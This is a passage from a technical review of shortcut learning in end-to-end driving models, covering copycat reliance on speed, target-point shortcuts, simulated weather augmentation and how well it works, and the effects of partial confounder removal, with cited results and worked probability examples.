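| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0 | 0 |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 | 47.0 |

Rain added 8 centimetres to the error, and removing the images added only 9. Halving the reported speed added almost 3 metres, although the cameras still had a clear view of the road.

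A car's current speed limits where it can be in three seconds, so any good planner should respond to a wrong speed reading. The result for blank images is stronger evidence of a fault, because no good planner could drive almost as well without seeing the road.

VAD's poor use of its cameras may be partly due to the roads in nuScenes, which are mostly straight. When Li and colleagues trained a simple planner to also map the road, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Straight driving dominates the average, so the improvement in turns has little effect on it. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) similarly attributes the problem to the choice of test data and metrics, and defends open-loop testing itself.

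### Hiding speed and steering

PlanTF confirmed the problem in closed-loop tests built from real traffic. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, used nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,300 hours of driving from four cities. Like ChauffeurNet, their planner receives the positions of road users from a separate perception system. They varied only what it knew about its own car and scored it from 0 to 100:

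| Information about the car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 |
| Position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering | 88.55 | 83.19 |
| The same, with some values hidden at random in training | 87.07 | 86.48 |

The planner given the car's past motion predicted the human driver's path best but drove worst. Removing the past motion didn't fully solve the problem, because the planner could still use the car's current state as a shortcut. In one left turn, changing the reported steering angle from about 9 to 29 degrees sent the planned path off the road.

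PlanTF's solution, shown in the last row, converts each value into a separate list of numbers and randomly drops some of these lists during training, but always keeps those for position and heading. The planner has to learn to drive without the other values, but can use them when they are available. This version had the best closed-loop score of the four and lost little in open-loop testing.

Shifting the car's position, as in ChauffeurNet, did not stop planners from copying past motion. The same position changes raised the closed-loop score from 71.86 to 81.35 for the planner given only the car's position and heading, but left it at about 65 for the planner given past motion.

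Hiding the car's motion harms a model that needs that information for something else. *CarPlanner* (2025) reports that hiding it helped a planner trained by imitation but harmed one trained by reinforcement learning. Without the car's motion history, the second planner was worse at estimating how good its actions were.

### Road users that do not matter

Other road users can become false cues because they often react to the same things the expert does. A row of cars slowing beside the road may predict braking as well as the red light does.

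Engineers can break such links by changing the traffic instead of the weather. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) combined altered scenes with contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for scenes that should count as equivalent and different features for scenes that should not. *CarPLAN* (2026), which presents a later planner, explains that PLUTO treats a scene as different if, for example, the vehicle ahead is removed or the traffic light is inverted. Unlike weather edits, which teach a model what to ignore, these edits teach it what to notice. If the features stayed the same after the car ahead disappeared, the planner could not be using that car as a reason to brake.

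In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured how much irrelevant road users influence forecasting models, which predict where vehicles will go. Five people watched each 20-second scene from Waymo's data and marked every road user that affected the recording car. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if even one person marked it, and on average only 13% were.

Deleting all the irrelevant road users should not change the car's path. Each model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured how far the best one was from the real path. The deletion changed this error by an average of 25–38% of its original size, depending on the model. Comparing the average error before and after the deletion would have hidden most of this effect. For one model, MultiPath++, the average rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the deletion made many predictions better and many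 others worse.

Not all of this sensitivity comes from spurious correlations. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by an average of 0.051 metres across the models. Deleting the relevant ones changed it by 0.145 metres, so the models distinguished between the two groups to some extent. A street with 87% of its traffic missing is also unusual, and some models seemed to use parked or distant cars to locate the road.

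Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced the average change in forecast error from 0.226 to 0.183 metres for a version of MultiPath++ trained on all vehicles. It also lowered the error itself from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. Randomly removing road users, moving or not, raised the error to 0.948 metres, presumably because more of those removed influenced the driving action. Like weather edits, deletions work best when they spare the causes of that action. However, Roelofs and colleagues tested forecasts without using them to drive a car.

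### Steering towards the next target point

Many driving models in CARLA also receive target points that mark the route. These are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The expert's path always passes through them, so a model can learn to steer straight at the next one without using sensor data about the road.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), found that this shortcut contributed a good deal to the success of earlier models. They trained two versions of a model called TransFuser, one with target points and one with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average, compared with 56% for the other, and never strayed far from the route. Whenever it drifted out of its lane, the next target point brought it back.

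The same habit is dangerous when the next point lies beyond a bend. TransFuser then cut the corner and drove into the oncoming lane, even though its own map of the road was quite accurate. The researchers suspected that this happened because the network averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded information about where things were. Replacing the averaging with an attention mechanism that kept this information raised route completion to 93% and reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras reduced these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre.

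*LEAD* (2025) reports that TransFuser++, which Jaeger and colleagues developed from these findings, still feeds the target point into the last stage of its planner. Nguyen (2025) redesigned the model to remove that shortcut.

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), from the research group KE:SAI, addresses target points and the copycat problem together. It identifies the car's speed and the target points as the two cues most likely to cause shortcut learning, and delays both. KE:SAI released a model with 68 million parameters and the complete method for training it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data.

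1. In pretraining, the network learns to recognise road users and the layout of the road from camera images, without either cue.
2. In midtraining, it learns to plan with the current speed but no target points. At a fork, the recordings contain several correct paths, and a planner trained to minimise the average error might aim between them. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion model, which can learn all the paths and choose one.
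3. In posttraining, the planner receives up to three target points, at 40, 60 and 80 metres. Each point is missing with a probability of 91%, so all three are missing in 75% of examples (0.91³). The part of the network that processes the images no longer changes.

The model also receives an image from one second earlier, which gives it information about motion beyond the car's speed. Including this image is a deliberate risk, since it could also help a model infer the previous action.

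Training took less than a day on one computer with eight NVIDIA H100 processors. In the AlpaSim simulator, the model outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, although Alpamayo 1 had learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving. Across six benchmarks, it roughly matched the best published models trained only by imitation and not tuned for a particular benchmark. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the shortcut measures, because the models also differ in data and design. KE:SAI's own experiments are better evidence of that effect. With the same amount of computing, adding target points only in the last stage worked better than supplying them from the start.

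### Why appearance still matters

In Li and colleagues' test, artificial rain reduced VAD's mapping accuracy from 47.0 to 13.0 but barely worsened its plans, because VAD made so little use of the map. Weather editing is usually defended on the grounds that planners depend on perception, which bad weather damages. That defence would apply to VAD if engineers stopped it from relying on the car's speed, because it would then have to use the map, and the errors caused by rain would begin to affect its driving.

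ChauffeurNet, PlanTF and PLUTO also have this problem. Their inputs contain no weather only because another system has already interpreted the sensor data. If fog hides another car from that system, the car will be missing from the planner's input, and withholding the self-driving car's past motion from the planner won't restore it.

Better perception is not enough, since TransFuser mapped a bend correctly and still cut the corner. Training such a model in simulated rain could improve its map without improving its driving. It makes sense to weaken the motion and route shortcuts before adding simulated rain, or at least at the same time.

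The perception argument mainly supports using simulated weather to train perception for bad conditions. It has less bearing on whether models treat weather as a reason to brake. In the earlier braking example, the model could not access the previous action, and its best strategy before any editing was to brake for rain. Hiding the previous action from a model that copies it could therefore make the model brake for rain instead, unless engineers also break the link between rain and braking in the training data.

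## Does training on simulated weather help in real weather?

Hiding a car's speed and past motion from a driving model makes it depend more on its cameras, so its training images matter more. Three separate questions determine whether simulated weather is realistic enough: whether the images look real, whether training on them improves performance in real bad weather, and whether that training stops the model from using weather as a false cue. The answers can differ, since a crude grey filter might teach a network to find cars at low contrast, while a convincing snowstorm might contain a faint pattern that lets the network tell it from real snow.

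As of October 2026, researchers had mostly used generated driving video for perception tasks and had judged it by image and video quality rather than its effect on planning, according to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026).

### How real the images look

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues at the British company Advai compared six ways of adding bad weather to a photograph. They took 40 clear-day images from ACDC and converted each one to fog, rain, snow and night. Two of the methods, imgaug and albumentations, are software libraries that apply fixed rules, such as adding noise or lowering the brightness. The other four are generative editors that follow written instructions: GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen Image Edit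 Plus from Alibaba and Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs.

Three vision-language models served as a jury. Each compared the edited image with the original and accepted the edit only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The jury also judged 40 real photographs of each weather condition. The table shows the percentage of images accepted, excluding Flux.

| Condition | Better rule-based library | GPT-Image-1 | Gemini | Qwen | Real photographs |
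|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 64.2 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| Rain | Below 20 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Snow | Below 20 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Night | 15.8 | 84.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 100 |
| All four | 26.3 | 85.8 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 96.0 |

Qwen's overall acceptance rate was about 3.6 times that of imgaug, the better library. Fog was the easiest condition, as expected from its short formula. Ruck and colleagues describe night as still challenging. This was true for Flux, whose night images were often too dark to show the street and passed only 17.6% of the time. The libraries also did badly at night, but they did even worse in snow, where the jury accepted only 3.3% of the images from albumentations. Gemini and Qwen did better at night than in rain or snow.

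Night did worst on another measure, which uses the features that CLIP computes from each image:

d_rel = d_k − d_0

Here d_k is the image's distance from real photographs of the intended condition, and d_0 is its distance from real bad-weather photographs of all kinds. Subtracting d_0 removes much of what all the street scenes have in common. Real night photographs scored 2.0 on average, while night images from the best editor scored 130.3. For snow, the scores were 1.6 and 6.3.

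Ruck and colleagues blame the measure for the poor night scores. Some almost black images from Flux, which the whole jury had rejected, scored better (92 to 142) than convincing night scenes from Gemini and Qwen (337 to 406). This is a good reason to trust the jury on appearance. But a driving model, like CLIP, is a neural network, and it could pick up the differences CLIP detects even if they don't bother a viewer. The scores don't show how large this problem is, because the edited and real images also show different streets.

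Qwen's rain matched real rain in the table, but this doesn't show that the two are indistinguishable, because the jury judged them differently. It knew which images were edits and judged those on two criteria, while real photographs only had to show convincing weather. Some real rain is also too light to be obvious, so an editor could score higher by exaggerating the rain. The jury members also disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edits, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 96.9% and 75.9%. Gemini may have detected flaws that the others missed, or it may have been stricter with images it knew to be edited. The four generative editors ranked in the same order with or without Gemini on the jury, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

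The libraries failed mainly because their weather looked fake. Qwen's images were rejected in only about 25 of 480 judgements, but two thirds of these rejections were solely because Qwen had changed the scene. In one foggy image, it removed a black car and a white van in the middle of the road. This is worse for training a driving model than unconvincing fog, because the labelled action may still be to brake for the missing van.

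### Small gains in recognising real traffic

The best way to find out whether simulated weather helps is to train a network on it and test the network on real bad weather. Assion, Gressner and colleagues did this in *A-BDD* (2024) with 1,820 daytime photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They used optical formulas and depth estimates to make 35 versions of each photograph, with different kinds and amounts of rain, fog, cloud and sun glare.

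Assion and colleagues started with a network that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or bus. It scored 61.4 out of 100 on ordinary BDD100K images but only 50.7 on real rain images from ACDC. Further training on the best of the 35 versions, which added moderate rain streaks, raised the rain score to 52.1. This gain of 1.4 points, which they report as a 2.8% improvement, closes only about an eighth of the gap. The gain is probably a little overestimated, because they used the same real rain images to choose the best of 30 training stages and to report the result.

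The heaviest combination of simulated rain effects, with streaks, wet road, lens droplets and fog, lowered the score to 48.4. A separate network trained to recognise weather classified over 91% of the images in the heavier combinations as fog, so the images may not have resembled rain closely enough.

Assion and colleagues also found some evidence that realism matters. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a network computes from two sets of images, to measure how far each version was from real rain. Across the 35 versions, a greater distance went with a lower score after training (correlation −0.77). But FID was better at identifying harmful edits than at finding the best one. One version with an overcast sky was closer to real rain than the best rain streaks (119.8 versus 126.0) but raised the score only to 50.9. Fog from the albumentations library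 was much further away, at 234.7, but raised it to 51.3.

Training on images from a generative editor also produced small gains on real images and much larger ones on simulated images. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on either clear images alone or a mixture of clear and edited ones. They did this once with images from the CARLA simulator and once with real photographs. The table gives the detection accuracy, out of 100, of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector.

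| Test condition | CARLA, clear training images | CARLA, with edited weather | Real, clear training images | Real, with edited weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88.1 | 83.8 | 63.5 | 72.8 |
| Fog | 63.5 | 78.1 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Night | 55.6 | 71.7 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| Rain | 68.0 | 68.8 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Snow | – | – | 41.3 | 43.5 |

The gain in fog was 14.6 points in the simulator but only 2.0 on real photographs. In real bad weather, only the gain at night was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test images. The largest real gain, 9.3 points, was in clear weather, even though the mixed training set had only half as many clear images. Learning to detect objects in bad weather can't explain the gain in clear weather. More varied training images may have helped the detector in general, or one training run may have gone better than the other by chance.

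YOLOv10, a faster detector, did not benefit. The accuracy of its medium-sized version rose by only 0.1 points in real fog and fell by 1.3 at night, 1.0 in rain and 0.9 in snow.

Gurbindo and colleagues had to inspect the edited images by hand and remove those with missing objects or extreme distortions. They edited 4,247 real photographs for each condition and discarded 30% of the fog images, 19% of the rain images, 11% of the snow images and 3% of the night images. They had kept the editing instructions weak to limit these errors, which researchers call hallucinations.

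Filtering out images in which the editor erased a car can itself create a false cue, because it removes only scenes that originally had cars. Suppose a close car is ahead in half of the edited fog images, and the editor erases it in 30% of those. Once the faulty images are removed, close cars remain in 35 of every 85 fog images, or 41%, so fog is now correlated with an empty road. Discarding the clear original along with each faulty copy would avoid this, because clear and foggy images would then show the same traffic.

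### Larger gains in planning

*FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that realistic simulated weather helps a planner. Its generator, built on the image model Stable Diffusion, draws a street scene from a lane map, boxes around the road users, a depth map and a written description. Jeong and colleagues removed all the real night and rain frames from the nuScenes training data. In separate experiments, they then converted a random 15% of the remaining frames to night, or 26% to rain, keeping the original labels. They trained the SparseDrive planner on the resulting data and tested it on real scenes.

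| Source of the converted frames | Night: object detection | Night: distance error | Rain: object detection | Rain: distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.62 | 1.40 m | 31.60 | 0.75 m |
| Hand-written filters | 7.42 | 1.24 m | 30.76 | 0.76 m |
| DriveArena | 8.89 | 1.09 m | 33.46 | 0.71 m |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.68 | 1.11 m | 33.93 | 0.73 m |
| FrozenDrive | 18.15 | 0.93 m | 35.15 | 0.58 m |

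FrozenDrive reduced the planning error by a third at night and by almost a quarter in rain. The planner without converted frames seems to have had 20 fewer rounds of perception training, but this can't explain why FrozenDrive did better than the filters, which had no effect on the planning error in rain. So the researchers who want better generators are right that crude weather was part of the problem. But better perception did not always lead to better plans. MagicDrive-V2 improved detection at night much more than DriveArena, an earlier generator, did, but the planning error was slightly higher with MagicDrive-V2.

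The test used only 12 scenes per condition. Scenes in nuScenes last about 20 seconds, so each result is based on roughly four minutes of driving. The night scenes have nearly consecutive numbers, which suggests they come from only a few drives. The test was also open-loop, and in such tests a smaller distance error is a poor guide to how well a model drives.

The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, training the planner directly on real night and rain frames. Jeong and colleagues trained the FrozenDrive generator on nuScenes, whose training set includes 2,863 real night frames and 5,060 real rain frames, so the generator learned from real examples that the planner wasn't allowed to use. Giving the planner those frames might have worked as well or better, much as repeating real images beat most of the generators in Reddy and colleagues' tests.

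Snow would be a better test of whether a generator can replace missing recordings, because nuScenes has no snow. FrozenDrive's snow scenes matched written descriptions of snowy driving better than scenes from competing generators did, with a CLIP score of 0.251 compared with 0.228 for DriveArena. Real snow images scored 0.271 and ordinary nuScenes images 0.195. But Jeong and colleagues had no snowy nuScenes scenes to test the planner on.

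*Drive&Gen* (2025) compares a planner trained further on real data alone with one that also received generated video. Adding generated video reduced the average distance error over five seconds from 0.7548 to 0.7333, or about 2 centimetres if the unit is metres. *Drive&Gen* describes the improvement in real rain as significant. The small overall gain fits the idea that generated weather is most useful when real recordings are scarce, although the planner, data and generator all differ from those in the FrozenDrive experiment.

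Neither experiment let the planner drive, but *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested four lane-keeping models as they drove in the Udacity simulator. The researchers used diffusion models to change the simulated surroundings, then retrained the lane-keeping models on a mixture of original and altered images. In the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions, the retrained models left the road or crashed 35.2% less often on average, and up to 81.7% less often in some conditions, such as fog.

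The four models had left the road or crashed only 31 times in total before retraining, so the improvement is measured against few failures. It is also weak evidence about real weather, because the retraining and the test took place in the same simulator. In Gurbindo and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain in fog disappeared outside the simulator. Baresi and colleagues also left out rain and snow edits, because a slippery road might require different steering.

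The results also give reason for caution about testing a driving model on unrealistic images. The editing method that human judges rated least realistic revealed the most failures, and an automatic check rejected about 48% of its images for changing the road. Some of the failures that remained may have been reactions to odd images rather than weaknesses that would matter on a real road.

### Why better vision is not the same as dropping a false cue

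None of these experiments tested whether a model stopped using weather to decide when to brake. Jeong and colleagues removed the real night and rain frames before training, and Gurbindo and colleagues started with clear images. Weather could not predict the right action in data that contained only one kind of weather, so the networks had no false weather cue to unlearn. The gains show that the networks became better at seeing in the dark or through rain.

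More accurate perception can still reduce a predictor's reliance on a spurious correlation. In the earlier braking example, a close car was ahead in 80% of rain frames and 20% of clear ones, and the best predictor made no use of a camera cue that was right 75% of the time. If training on simulated rain raised the cue's accuracy to 85%, a "no car" cue in rain would lower the probability of a close car from 80% to 41%, and the predictor would no longer brake. The weather would still affect its estimate, because the same cue in clear weather would give a probability of only 4%.

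Removing that influence requires breaking the link in the data, which edited copies do only if the model can't tell them from the originals.

### How a trace brings the false cue back

Suppose a share d of the edited frames carries a trace that the model can spot. For every 100 original rain frames, there are also 100 clear frames that the editor has turned into rain. The originals show a close car 80 times, and the edited frames show one 20 times. If we set aside the edited frames with a trace, 100 originals and 100(1 − d) edited frames remain. The probability of a close car in rain without a trace is then

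(0.8 + 0.2(1 − d)) / (1 + (1 − d)) = (1 − 0.2d) / (2 − d)

Every image on the road has no editing traces, so the model would apply this probability there. The table shows how the probability changes with d when the camera cue is right 75% of the time, as before.

| Edited frames with a trace | Probability of a close car in rain without a trace | Same, after a "no car" cue | Best decision after a "no car" cue |
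|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | Don't brake |
| Half | 60% | 33% | Don't brake |
| 90% | 75% | 49% | Don't brake |
| All | 80% | 57% | Brake |

The weather again outweighs the camera in the decision when (1 − 0.2d) / (2 − d) exceeds 0.75, which happens when d is above 10/11, or about 91%. The decision is therefore fairly tolerant of imperfect editing, but the probabilities are more sensitive to it. If half of the edited frames contain a trace, the chance of a close car after a "no car" cue is 33% in rain but only 18% in clear weather, a difference that could still affect the self-driving car's speed.

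The tolerance also depends on how reliable the camera cue is. If the cue is right only 65% of the time, the model relies on the weather instead once d exceeds two thirds. A trace is more harmful when visibility is poor, which is when rain and fog matter most.

Training encourages the model to find such traces. If every edited frame has one, the model can use separate rules for edited and untouched frames and reach 80% accuracy on the training data, compared with 75% without traces. The model would appear to have improved while going back to braking for rain on the road.

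Generated images can contain traces that people can't see. Work on detecting AI-generated images has found that they can differ from real ones in compression, resolution and the amount of fine detail. Matching real and generated images pixel by pixel does not remove all of these differences, according to *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025). FrozenDrive may be an example. It generates images at 448 by 800 pixels and then enlarges them to 900 by 1,600, so they contain less fine detail than real photographs. A planner that shrinks its input images might not detect this difference.

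Engineers can remove the simplest traces by saving all frames at the same resolution and compression. They could also pass every original through the generator without changing its weather, so that all the training frames carry the same trace. They would then have to drop the untouched originals, since keeping them would preserve the link between untouched rain and braking. The drawback is that the model would not see an untouched image until it was on the road.

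Ning and colleagues may reduce the problem by training their generator to reproduce real bad-weather video. Training a second network to distinguish the generated frames from real footage would show how many traces remain. The share of generated frames it identified would give a rough estimate of d, which a jury's opinion of the snow can't provide.

### Telling the model which pixels are edited

Instead of hiding the traces, engineers can train a model not to rely on the edited parts of an image. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that whoever edits an image can find out which pixels changed.

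Their method compares each edited image with its original, pixel by pixel, and chooses a threshold automatically. The result is a mask M, which is 0 where the image changed a lot and 1 where it stayed nearly the same. The network then trains with

L = L_cls + α ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖²

L_cls is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, and f_y(x) is the network's score for the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓ f_y(x) measures how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by 1 − M keeps only its values at the edited pixels, so the loss includes a penalty, weighted by α, whenever those pixels affect that score.

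Nagano and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of images in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Ordinary training gave 62.2% accuracy. Adding images with edited backgrounds raised this to 71.4%, and the penalty raised it to 80.7%. The penalty helped much less on two other sets, raising accuracy from 83.5% to 84.4% on wildlife photographs and from 71.7% to 72.0% on a set of 200 bird species. The penalty seems most useful when the training data contain a strong false cue.

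In a related test, a network had to locate birds in images made by cutting and pasting, and the mask itself was responsible for the benefit. The network scored 62.3% without a penalty, 65.1% with a penalty that used the correct mask, and 60.5% with one that used a random mask. The mask did not have to be exact in the background experiments, where making the unedited area 30% too large or too small lowered accuracy by less than one point.

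Weather is a harder case because it changes the important objects as well as the background. In the fog from the earlier example, an object's pixels move 18% of the way towards the fog's colour at 10 metres, 63% at 50 metres and 95% at 150 metres. A mask based on the size of the change would tend to mark distant traffic as edited, and the penalty would train the model to ignore that traffic.

A team training a driving model could instead build the mask from the outlines of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings. The penalty would then discourage the model from relying on the sky or the wet road between the cars. But a generator that redraws the whole frame also redraws the cars, so it could leave a trace in the pixels inside the mask, where the penalty doesn't apply.

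## How many confounders can simulated changes reach?

Even an edit that leaves no trace breaks only the link between the expert's action and the factor the edit changes. Engineers must first suspect that factor, and their software must be able to render it. Rain meets both conditions. A billboard before a busy junction probably doesn't, because nobody would think to vary it. Tang and colleagues start from this limit when they claim that feature corrections cover more confounders. How serious the limit is depends on how many factors affect a driving model, and on what happens when engineers deal with only some of them.

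### Five factors and 96 combinations

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe driving conditions by five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. They trained most of their models on a single combination, usually a rural road on a dry summer day with other cars. They then changed up to three factors and tested the models in VISTA, a simulator from MIT. The score is the share of each run that the car completed before a failure.

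| Change | Average drop in score |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Rural to urban, spring to summer, day to night | 72.9% |

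The effects of separate changes can't simply be added together. If they could, driving in a city at night would lower performance by 62 points, but the actual drop was smaller than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again. Combining a change of season with nightfall lowered performance far more than the separate results would predict. Engineers therefore can't work out the effect of a combination by testing each factor on its own.

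The average losses for single changes are hard to compare because they cover different models. Rain has the smallest, which would suggest that weather editing remedies a minor problem, but that figure seems to rest on only one model. All the listed rain tests took place in a city in summer, so rain was a single change only for a model trained in a dry summer city. That model used pretrained features from a large vision network trained on huge collections of images, and it scored 93.1% in the rain. The averages for cities and darkness include weaker models trained from scratch. A model with the same pretrained features, trained only on rural summer days, lost 39.4 points in the city and 7.9 points at night, the latter about as much as the other model lost in rain.

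### Recorded weather in a simulator

VISTA can move the car sideways, but it can't simulate changes in weather, such as a dry street becoming wet. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the simulator calculates where the car has moved, finds the real camera frame recorded nearest to that position, projects the frame into 3D and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint.

The rain, snow, darkness and seasons therefore come from real drives. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) used about two hours of recordings for nearly the same conditions that Mallak and Maalouf later tested. Only the other cars and the animals seem to be virtual.

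Recordings made in real snow leave no doubt about whether the snow is realistic, but a test in different weather is also a test on a different recording, perhaps with narrower streets or more parked cars. When tested in the city, Mallak and Maalouf's best model, which was trained on rural summer days, scored 60.6% on a dry day, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make city driving easier. The dry daytime recording probably contains harder streets, which confounds the comparison. A good weather generator could avoid this by showing the same street in every condition.

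The study also covers far fewer than 96 combinations. The results for the best model include only 16, and none of them has rain at night, rain on a country road or snow in a city. Each run lasts 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds. Mallak and Maalouf list the use of a simulator and the coarse categories as limitations.

Uneven coverage undermines one of their recommendations. They report that a model trained in winter snow performs best on single changes, scoring 98.0% compared with 65.5% for a model trained in summer. But only one of the 16 conditions differs from snowy winter driving in a single factor, with an animal in place of a car. The summer model was tested on five single changes, including a switch to the city and a switch to night.

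Redrawing real frames can even create a new false cue. When the car strays far from the middle of the lane, VISTA has no recorded image for part of the view and leaves those pixels black. Wang and colleagues found that their driving model had learned to recover its position by using these black pixels, which don't appear on real roads.

### Balancing the weather but not the time of day

Most of Mallak and Maalouf's models trained in one kind of weather, so weather couldn't become a false cue for braking. The earlier braking example shows what can happen when engineers remove only one of two false cues from the training data.

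Suppose a close car is ahead in 80% of night frames and 20% of daytime frames, just as it is in 80% of rain frames and 20% of clear ones. If weather and time of day are independent once we know whether a close car is ahead, their effects on the odds of braking multiply. Rain and darkness each multiply the odds by 4, while clear weather and daylight each divide them by 4. The camera cue, which is right 75% of the time, multiplies or divides them by 3.

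On a rainy night the odds of braking are 16 to 1, and a "no car" cue lowers them only to 5.3 to 1, so the model still brakes. On a clear day it never brakes. On a rainy day or a clear night, the effects of weather and time cancel out, so the model follows the camera.

Suppose that only the correlation between weather and the right action reverses when the model is deployed. The weather then predicts that action in 20% of frames, while the time of day still predicts it in 80%.

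1. Both point to the right action in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of frames, and the model is right.
2. Both point to the wrong action in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of frames, and the model is wrong.
3. They disagree in the other 68%. The camera decides and is right three quarters of the time, which adds 51%.

The total is 67%. By the same steps, the model is also right 67% of the time if only the time link reverses.

Engineers then add a copy of every frame with the opposite weather and the same label. Rain no longer changes the odds of braking, but darkness still multiplies them by 4, while a detection by the camera multiplies them by only 3. The best predictor therefore brakes at night and not by day, whatever the camera detects.

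| Training data | Both links hold | Only weather reverses | Only time reverses | Both reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 88% | 67% | 67% | 28% |
| Weather balanced | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Weather and time balanced | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Balancing the weather raises accuracy from 67% to 80% if only the weather link reverses, but lowers it from 67% to 20% if only the time link does. Before the editing, the camera affected the model's decision only in frames where the two false cues cancelled each other. For example, on a rainy afternoon with a close car ahead that the camera detects, the odds of braking were 4 × ¼ × 3 = 3 to 1, so the model braked. After the editing, they are ¼ × 3 = 0.75 to 1, so it doesn't brake.

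Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of this for a simplified linear model. Each cue has a strength s, which in the braking example is the logarithm of its effect on the odds: 1.10 for the camera and 1.39 for each false cue. For a given group of situations, the margin M is the strength of the true cue, plus the strengths of the false cues that happen to point the right way, minus those of the false cues that mislead. The model is right when M is above zero. Removing a helpful false cue j makes the group fail exactly when

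0 < M ≤ s_j

On the rainy afternoon, M is 1.10 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.10. That is less than 1.39, so balancing the weather causes the failure.

Under the same theory, engineers need to remove only enough false cues for the true cue to outweigh the remaining ones combined. If training in simulated rain raised the camera's accuracy from 75% to 85%, the factor by which it changes the odds would grow from 3 to 5.7. The remaining time cue has a factor of 4, so the model would follow the camera and be right in 85% of cases, however either link changed. With a third false cue of the same strength, the remaining false cues would together outweigh the camera again.

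Alavi also proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as engineers remove more false cues. But weather editing doesn't raise it in the braking example, where the worst group contains the frames in which both false cues and the camera mislead. The model gets all of these frames wrong before and after the editing. It also gets every frame wrong when the camera is right but both false cues mislead.

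### A Whac-A-Mole problem in photographs

Real networks show the same pattern. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Their network had to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country vehicles, such as trucks. They pasted each vehicle onto a city or country background and put a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of vehicle 95% of the time.

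The first column of results gives accuracy on images like those in training. The other columns show by how many points accuracy fell when the background, the object or both didn't match the car.

| Method | Matching images | Background differs | Object differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Reweighting by background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
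| Reweighting by object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Reweighting by both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| An older image-editing method | 96.8 | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Reweighting, which gives more influence to the groups with the most errors, more than doubled the drop from the cue the researchers had not targeted. The older editing method did much less harm. It stopped the network from relying on the object and worsened the background problem by only 0.7 points.

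Li and colleagues also tested edits on ImageNet, where many training photos of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding this kind of watermark to the test photos raised a network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training on images with altered textures, the gain was 36 points, which they count as a stronger reliance on watermarks. But ImageNet has only 50 test photos of each category, so the six-point difference is three photos.

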